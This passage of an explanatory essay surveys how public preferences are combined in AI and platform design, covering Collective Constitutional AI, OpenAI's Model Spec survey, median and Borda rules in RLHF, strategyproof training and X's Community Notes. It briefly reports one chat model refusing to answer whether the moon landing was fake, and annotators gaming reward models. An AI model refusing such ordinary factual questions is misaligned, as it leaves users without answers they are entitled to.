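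Standard routing software usually minimizes total distance or cost. The members needed it to respect the weight, volume and distance that each of them could manage, and to let each of them start from a different place. They also wanted it to share the riding fairly. The researchers turned this wish into a second objective, which was to minimize the standard deviation of the members' route lengths:

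imbalance = √(average of (route length − average route length)²)

Suppose three members could ride 10, 20 and 30 km, or 21, 22 and 23 km. The first plan has a total of 60 km and an imbalance of 8.2 km, while the second has a total of 66 km and an imbalance of 0.8 km. Software that only minimized total distance would choose the first plan, but putting enough weight on balance would make it choose the second.

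The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible plans, scores them, and combines and alters the better ones to make new plans. They chose it partly because they could explain it to members who weren't specialists. Compared with a version that minimized distance alone, the final version reduced the imbalance from 7.92 km to 0.81 km and no longer exceeded members' limits, but it moderately increased total distance.

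These results compare versions of the software and don't show whether members earned more or found the work easier. Equal distances can also mean unequal work if one route is hilly. And if one member can ride only 15 km, the software can equalize distances only by keeping everyone's route near 15 km. But the couriers changed the objective itself, which the DoorDash campaigners could not do.

### Rules for chat assistants

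A company with hundreds of millions of users can't talk to all of them, as a cooperative can with its members, so it has to consult a sample. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first large attempts to do this. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked 1,002 Americans how a chatbot should behave.

It used a training method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, or constitution, with entries such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model uses the principles to choose one answer from each pair, and those choices provide feedback for training. Anthropic already had a constitution, so the researchers could train one model on that and another on the public's version, keeping everything else the same.

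The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, although the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding any. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

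Software sorted people into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that was likely to agree with it:

score = agreement in group A × agreement in group B

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, it scores 0.38, even if the first group is twice as large and 77% of all participants therefore agree. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

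*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score partly answers the objection, because a large group can't simply outvote a smaller one. But it protects only the groups the software finds. If a minority of 5% is spread across both groups, every member could reject a principle and barely affect the principle's score.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior instead of forbidding bad behavior. The models trained on the two constitutions were similar in ability but differed in several other ways.

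| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2–3 points lower for every political group | Higher |

The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability. The public model probably matched political opinions less closely because it tended to decline to give any. But when asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

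Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which means people would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons. That result was only just statistically significant, and one of the paper's tables labels the score "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning.

Because only the constitutions differed, they almost certainly caused the consistent drop in bias. It is less clear whether the public's involvement caused it. The researchers removed repetition from the public's list, while Anthropic's used the word "harmless" six times, and the public's principles were worded more positively. Either difference may have contributed. Testing a third constitution, written by Anthropic's staff in the style of the public one, would help separate these explanations. The researchers also had no direct measure of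 whether a model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out in earlier work. The participants never decided what the model should do when two principles conflict.

The two models were experimental, but Anthropic added one principle from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024. The principle was about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

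OpenAI also used public input to revise the Model Spec, its rules for models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

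The 80% figure may overstate people's agreement with the Spec, because the model doing the ranking had also learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some for the next version and deferred or rejected others. OpenAI uses the Spec as a framework for training and evaluation, so the survey affected the rules for a widely used product. But OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants or report how much the changes altered the replies users get.

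### How much say people get

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four degrees of participation. The examples in the last column are approximate, because a project can give people more say over some decisions than others.

| Degree | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences among options that others have prepared | Ranking replies for OpenAI |
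| Include | Discuss those options | Discussing whether some groups' votes should count more at 412 Food Rescue |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | Drivers designing new bonuses |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | The São Paulo cooperative, if its members control the finished software |

Most projects are nearer the top of the table. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on AI systems whose designers said they had used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers.

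| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the type of model, its inputs, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Discuss the process and their own role in it early on | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 cases. None of the projects let people reject AI altogether, though this is partly because the researchers looked only at projects that were building AI. They mainly searched computing conferences, so they could also have missed community projects that nobody wrote up for that audience.

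Many of the interviewees had wanted to give people more power, but ran into deadlines, funding limits and managers with other priorities. Some used stand-ins, such as teachers who played the part of children. Others trained models to represent people, as Lee and colleagues did, because nobody can vote on 100 deliveries a day. Such models can go out of date. In one project, people's priorities changed a lot while they were answering questions about them. Lee and colleagues planned to let people update their models, but this would help only if people remembered to do it.

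### Unpaid work, missing people and the owner's veto

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a system look more democratic than it is. They point out that people already do a great deal of unpaid work for AI, such as identifying objects in pictures to prove they are human. Calling this participation would give companies credit for labor they didn't pay for. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer alternatives and pay people.

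Paying participants addresses the complaint about labor, but it doesn't give them more influence. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, so someone who attended all four individual sessions would have earned about $40 to $45. Participants may also get tired of giving opinions that change nothing, which *The Right to AI* (2025) calls participation fatigue.

The people who take part may also differ from those the system affects most. At 412 Food Rescue, the researchers left out the people who ate the food, because the charity didn't have their contact details and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the delivery process. Employees of the recipient organizations spoke for them instead. All the participants were white except one, who was Asian. OpenAI's survey required people to read English. Targeted recruitment can correct some of this, and Lee and colleagues planned to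 use it along with lessons on how the system works. Random selection would reduce the organizers' influence over who takes part, but a small random sample might include nobody from a badly affected minority.

The most serious criticism is that participants usually can't make the owner do anything. Sloane and colleagues describe city planning workshops that exist to satisfy a permit requirement, where the experts may ignore what people say. Contributing part of a system doesn't guarantee a say in it either. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems assembled from many people's models, but acknowledges that the researchers ran the systems centrally and that contributors didn't govern them.

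Some of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees replied that a little participation is better than none. One said that two hours with users was worthwhile if it brought the design closer to what the users needed. That is reasonable for decisions like screen layout. Delgado and colleagues answer that token participation can be worse than none if it exploits people or replaces a process that would have given them real power. For example, a company that has surveyed 1,000 people may find it easier to dismiss a demand for a binding vote.

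A better reply is to settle in advance what the participants will decide. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a citizens' committee set some parameters of a budgeting algorithm before it ran, and these affected which projects got money. Each participant then received a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their share of the virtual budget. A company could similarly promise to adopt any proposal that passed a set level of support, apart from a published list of exceptions, and to explain each refusal. People who disliked the terms could stay away, and *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that abstaining can be a form of participation.

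When workers own the platform, no company can veto their choices, but they have to absorb any added work or expense. If fairer routes add 10% to the distance, the São Paulo couriers have to ride farther or charge customers more, while competing with platforms that don't try to balance the work. *OpenCourier* (2025) proposes an open protocol for community-owned delivery platforms, which could spare each cooperative from building everything itself. Members would still have to agree on how much extra distance a fairer route is worth.

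## How should conflicting preferences be combined?

Most personal settings don't need a vote. If one person wants tutorials and another wants quarrels, a recommender can give each a different feed, and a compromise would make one or both worse off. Conflict arises when people have to share a result. A company may train one chat model for everyone, so its default tone and refusals reach people who would have chosen differently. Attention is shared too. If 1,000 people each see 100 posts a day, authors compete for a fixed 100,000 views. Some feeds also affect people who never see them, such as strangers who get angry replies from someone who asked for more quarrels.

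In these cases somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision.

### The mean and the median

Suppose five people share a feed and want political posts to make up 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90% of it. The mean of their answers is 38% and the median, or middle answer, is 30%.

Under the mean, the second person has a reason to lie. Reporting 0 instead of 0.2 lowers the result from 0.38 to 0.34, which is closer to what they want. The same lie leaves the median at 0.3. They could move the median only by reporting more than 0.3, which would take it further from 0.2. Similarly, people above the median could move it only by reporting less than 0.3, which would take it further from their preferences. The person in the middle already has what they want.

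If the mean is used and everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them, the first three people report 0, the other two report 1, and the result is 0.4. The answers then show only whether each person wanted to raise or lower the result, not the value they preferred.

The median resists this because it ignores distance. The fifth person could want 0.41 or 1 and the result would still be 0.3. That seems fair if the fifth person is being stubborn, but less so if political news matters far more to them than to the other four.

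The argument for the median assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favorite value and likes the result less the further it moves from that value in either direction. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules are strategyproof for such preferences, among rules that ask only for people's favorite values, treat everyone alike and never choose a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction. With n people, such a rule is strategyproof only if it takes the median of their n votes and n − 1 fixed votes that nobody casts.

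| Four fixed votes | Result for the five people |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.3, the ordinary median |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, the lowest answer |

Nobody can gain by lying under any of these rules, but the rules give different results, so whoever picks the fixed votes has a lot of influence.

Some preferences have more than one peak. The fifth person might want either a serious news feed or no politics at all, and find anything in between annoying. By reporting 0 instead of 0.9, they could lower the median to 0.2, which they prefer to 0.3.

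Combining preferences is harder when people choose several settings at once. Someone may want many political posts if the feed also removes insults, and few if it doesn't, so they have no single honest answer about politics. Some settings also have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose three people divide a feed among friends, news and videos, and each gives 80% to a different category and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every category is 10%, which leaves 70% of the feed empty. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that this problem is general. The median resists manipulation but can produce inconsistent decisions, and requiring both consistency and resistance to manipulation leads to an impossibility result. There are exceptions for particular problems. In 2019, Rupert Freeman and his co-authors found rules for dividing a budget that are strategyproof if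 people judge each division by its total distance from the one they prefer. These rules move the fixed votes until the medians add up to 100%.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Voting on whole options has its own problems. Suppose three people rank a tutorial, a quarrel and a news report:

- Ana: tutorial, quarrel, news
- Ben: quarrel, news, tutorial
- Cleo: news, tutorial, quarrel

Two of the three people prefer the tutorial to the quarrel, two prefer the quarrel to the news, and two prefer the news to the tutorial. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

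Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule can fully solve the problem. His theorem covers rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
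- No single person's preferences always prevail.

People can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, a problem Arrow's theorem doesn't cover. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, covers this problem for rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the rule either always picks the same person's favorite among those options or sometimes lets somebody get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The theorem doesn't show how often people could gain in practice, or whether they would know enough about other people's rankings to try.

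Neither theorem makes a reasonable collective decision impossible, because each depends on assumptions that a platform may be able to avoid.

| Change | Arrow's theorem | Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Offer only two options | Majority voting works | Majority voting is strategyproof |
| Vote on one scale, with single-peaked preferences | Majorities no longer go round in a circle | The median is strategyproof |
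| Ask how strongly people feel | Adding up scores avoids the problem, if one person's 8 means the same as another's | People can exaggerate their scores |
| Use chance | A lottery gives a result without a group ranking | Following a randomly chosen person is strategyproof |

A platform can therefore use the median with some confidence to set a shared limit on one number, such as the weight on comments. Building one model that suits everyone on every subject is much harder.

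### The vote inside model training

Companies that train chat models on people's comparisons already use a rule for combining preferences, whether or not they chose it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two replies. The company uses these choices to fit a reward model, which scores replies, and trains the chat model to produce replies that score highly. The usual method for fitting the scores assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so it treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion.

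*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people really disagree, standard preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count, the average chance that a reply beats each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data and that each reply can be given any score. WeBuildAI's designers openly chose the same rule for food donations.

Suppose annotators rank three replies to a disputed political question. The first takes a side, the second explains both sides and the third declines to answer. Sixty percent rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the reply that explains both sides first, the refusal second and the reply that takes a side last.

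takes a side = (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

explains both sides = (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7

declines = (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

The balanced reply wins, although most people prefer the one that takes a side. Many would call this a good result, since the balanced reply is nobody's last choice. But if slightly more than a third of the majority falsely claimed to prefer a refusal to the balanced reply, the balanced reply's score would fall below 0.6 and the majority's favorite would win.

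Steps that look purely technical can overturn it too. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent projects reduce each comparison to its majority answer before training. Replies then rank by how many comparisons they win, and the reply that takes a side wins both of its comparisons. Near-duplicates can also change the ranking. Suppose the software generates four wordings of the reply that takes a side, and people choose between these at random. Each wording now scores 0.54 and the balanced reply scores 0.52, even though nobody has changed their mind. One proposed correction gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

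Comparisons also hide how much people care. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants, 80% of them from high-income families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the information costs a high-income student 1 unit of benefit and gives a low-income student 10, including it helps on average:

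0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

The comparisons still go against it by four to one. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. A company needs other information. Halpern and colleagues describe theoretical results in which two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can be enough to separate mild preferences from strong ones.

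A reward model can at least record that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each reply, using data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. A model that scored replies by the low end of its predicted range did so on 13%, and was only slightly worse at recognizing helpful replies to ordinary questions.

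Real reward models can have a more basic fault, because they can't score each reply separately. They calculate scores from features that many replies share, so changing the weight on one feature changes all of those scores. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied models that add up weighted features. They prove that the standard method, and a wide family of similar ones, can rank one reply above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen when ranking that pair correctly would make the model fit thousands of other comparisons less well. Their proof uses constructed cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They also designed a rule that always respects unanimous preferences, and that follows the majority's ranking whenever one exists and the model can express it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards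 in Alignment* (2026) turns these two requirements into a training algorithm that violates them less often than the standard method, but still needs a faster version for large sets of replies.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that companies should make these choices deliberately, including whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. That is hard to dispute, since otherwise the result would depend on the wording of sampled replies. But it leaves open what role the annotators have. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who apply the company's own judgment, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. The 40% in the example may simply have made mistakes if they were applying the company's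 guidelines, but if they represent the public, discarding their view needs a justification.

### Training that nobody can game

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the finished model. In an example adapted from the paper, Dana cares only about thoroughness and Eli only about humor. One reply scores 0.5 on each quality, and the other scores 0.75 on thoroughness and 0 on humor. If both people are honest, the first reply has a total value of 1 and beats the second, which has 0.75. But suppose Dana claims to hate humor as much as Eli enjoys it. Their opinions about humor then cancel out, the first reply's apparent value drops to 0.5, and Dana gets the more thorough reply.

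A single dishonest annotator can provably make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly. Unfortunately, preventing this completely can do just as much harm. With k annotators, any fully strategyproof method has to follow one person or consider only two options, so in the worst case it can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit.

Their compromise estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight for each quality, and chooses the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the errors in those estimates. People can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each person provides more comparisons, roughly halving when the number quadruples. The guarantee requires that the model can adjust every quality independently, which isn't possible for thoroughness and brevity.

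A system can also use chance to combine conflicting preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a system that repeatedly chooses between two options. If it settles each choice by a separate vote and counts only which option people prefer, nobody gains by exaggerating. It could also pick one person at random for each question and do what they would do, so a view held by 30% of people would decide about 30% of the answers. They prove that a single model can match this lottery's average benefits, either exactly or as closely as its designers like.

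They also prove that ordinary RLHF amounts to such a lottery, and is therefore strategyproof, if annotators answer consistently and the training questions match those the model will face. In the lottery, a reply that 60% of people prefer wins 60% of the time. The majority could gain by lying in the earlier example because the company trains the model to give the top-scoring reply every time, so a small lie can change every answer. Real companies also push their models toward high scores, so the proof probably doesn't apply to most finished products.

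A lottery can also treat a minority badly. If a few people care enormously about a choice and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, a randomly chosen person will usually decide against the few, as in the Pell Grant example. In theory, the loss of total benefit has no upper limit, but it was limited in the four sets of real choices the researchers examined, which were about kidney transplants, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems.

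### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

Another approach is to favor what people approve of despite their other disagreements. This is called bridging-based ranking, and its best-known use is X's Community Notes. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, other contributors rate the notes, and X shows only notes that score highly enough. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for predicting a rating:

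predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful;
- i_u is how generous this rater is;
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints;
- i_n is how helpful the note seems after accounting for everything else.

The software learns the positions by finding people whose ratings tend to agree, without labels for who is on the left or right. The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The software also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for i_u and i_n as for f_u and f_n, so it attributes one-sided enthusiasm to viewpoint where possible. X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and rates it unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or less. Notes in between need more ratings.

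Suppose raters belong to two camps, at positions 1 and −1, and μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for every rater. If we ignore the penalties, the formula treats two notes as follows.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| First camp | 900 raters, 90% approve | 500 raters, 70% approve |
| Second camp | 100 raters, 10% approve | 500 raters, 70% approve |
| Overall approval | 82% | 70% |
| f_n | 0.40 | 0 |
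| i_n | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

The note with less overall approval appears because both camps like it. Another thousand ratings from the first camp wouldn't get the partisan note shown, whereas a simple count of reports favors whichever group is larger or better organized. People could still try to cheat by rating ordinary notes as the other camp would, so that their ratings of the notes they care about are treated as that camp's.

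The notes that X shows seem to reduce the spread of the posts they appear on. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 got a note. They compared each post that got a note with a weighted average of posts that had similar earlier engagement and a proposed note that X never showed. After a note appeared, reposts were 46.1% lower than expected and views were 13.5% lower. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because much of the spread came before the note. Earlier findings were less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one team that first estimated a 61% reduction in spread and later found no effect on engagement.

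Most Community Notes never appear. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), raters reached consensus on only 11.5% of notes. Some of the rest had fewer than the required five ratings, and others lacked support from raters with different viewpoints. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that a displayed note can later disappear when raters who differ from its early supporters reduce the consensus.

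A rule that requires agreement will favor subjects on which people can agree. A note saying that a photograph of a flood is ten years old should pass easily, but an accurate note about a disputed election may fail because one camp doesn't want to believe it. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that the results determine both which information people see and which contributors shape public debate. Contributors whose views rarely prevail may stop rating notes, and if they do, agreement among the remaining contributors means less.

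The formula also uses only one scale of viewpoints. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X does this to avoid reading too much into limited data, and that it expects to add dimensions as the data grow. Until then, the formula gives no special protection to a minority spread across both camps. The public constitution for Anthropic's model had the same weakness.

Platforms could rank a whole feed using the same principle that Community Notes uses to decide which notes to show. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of this with a browser extension that changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative, "Diverse Approval", replaced political posts with ones that a language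 model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

Together, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own side and the other side narrowed by about 1.5 points, which would reverse roughly two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the US. That is a small effect for any one person, though the extension worked only on desktop computers and people posting on X had no reason to change what they wrote. "Diverse Approval" had no statistically significant effect on its own, and it reduced the time people spent on X. Two alternatives did have significant effects. One added reliable news, and the other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. People also reported slightly worse experiences overall. Bridging may be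 worth using for some shared decisions, but these results are weak grounds for overriding the feed someone has chosen.

### Personal settings inside shared limits

It would be sensible to let people choose for themselves wherever they can and to decide only the limits collectively. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose a three-tier system of this kind for language models, in which governments or international bodies set the outer limits, organizations set narrower ones, and users adjust the model within both. The published rules for ChatGPT and Claude already have a similar order of priority, except that OpenAI and Anthropic write most of the limits themselves.

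The same idea could work for a feed. Suppose five people vote on the highest comment weight that anyone may choose, because heavier weights lead to more angry replies to strangers. They propose 2, 5, 8, 10 and 50, so the median limit is 8. Someone who wanted 20 has to settle for 8, but anyone can choose a weight from 0 to 8 without asking the group. The median works best for votes on a single number, like this one. Voting on a limit also decides much less than voting on one weight for everyone, so fewer people have a reason to fight over it.

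It is hard to decide which settings need a limit. An effect on someone else can't be enough to justify a collective rule, because almost every setting has one. Muting an author, for example, means that author loses a reader. Harassment is a much stronger reason for a limit because its targets can't easily avoid it, whereas no author is entitled to a particular reader's attention. Some choices are harmful only when many people make them. If everyone hid unknown authors, new authors couldn't find an audience. A rule that reserved two of every 100 posts for newcomers would give them 2,000 of the 100,000 daily views in the earlier example, with very little inconvenience to each reader.

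Limits could also protect people from their own settings. Halpern and colleagues note that a model tailored to each user may narrow the information users get and reinforce what they already think, which has led some researchers to call for limits on personalization. Such limits are harder to justify than those that protect strangers, because they override people's choices for their own good. Reminding people what their settings leave out would usually be a better first step than a ban.

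### Who sets the limits, and who is left out?

Whoever sets the limits can recreate the problem that personal control was meant to solve. A company may call a limit a safety measure when it mainly protects advertising, and a government may use one to hide criticism. Users have fewer conflicts of interest, but the few who vote on limits may not represent the rest. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their methods concentrate power in whoever chooses the weights and limits, but don't say who that should be. They note that companies already make such choices when they choose which annotators to hire. Publishing the choices would at least let people object to them.

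My own sliders can't protect me if a majority controls the limits... 

Someone in a minority might put the objection that way, and using the median doesn't resolve it. If 60% of people want a limit of 2 and 40% want a limit of 10, the median is 2, however much the 40% care. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest setting a floor and choosing the model with the greatest total benefit among those that leave nobody below it. In effect, this gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Without a floor, the standard method, the lottery and the model with the greatest total benefit all left some people worse off than random answers would have. A floor prevented that, but average benefit fell as the floor rose, mainly because meeting the wishes of a small number of people left everyone else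 worse off.

Floors give unusual people a lot of power, whether they are vulnerable or merely unreasonable. They also give people a reason to exaggerate, since whoever seems to be losing most gets extra weight. A floor for groups would be harder for one person to exploit, but the platform would have to know who belonged to which group. For the most serious harms, a fixed rule is safer than any calculation. A ban on threats, for example, shouldn't depend on how many people voted for it or how upset the target claims to be.

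Fixed rules matter even more for people who don't use the system. If neighbors spread a false rumor about someone in a local feed, that person may have no account there, and so can't change settings, rate notes or vote on the limits. A platform could include non-users in random surveys, but most of them won't know that a ranking affects them until something goes wrong. They need a way to complain without opening an account, and someone who doesn't work for the platform to decide the complaint.
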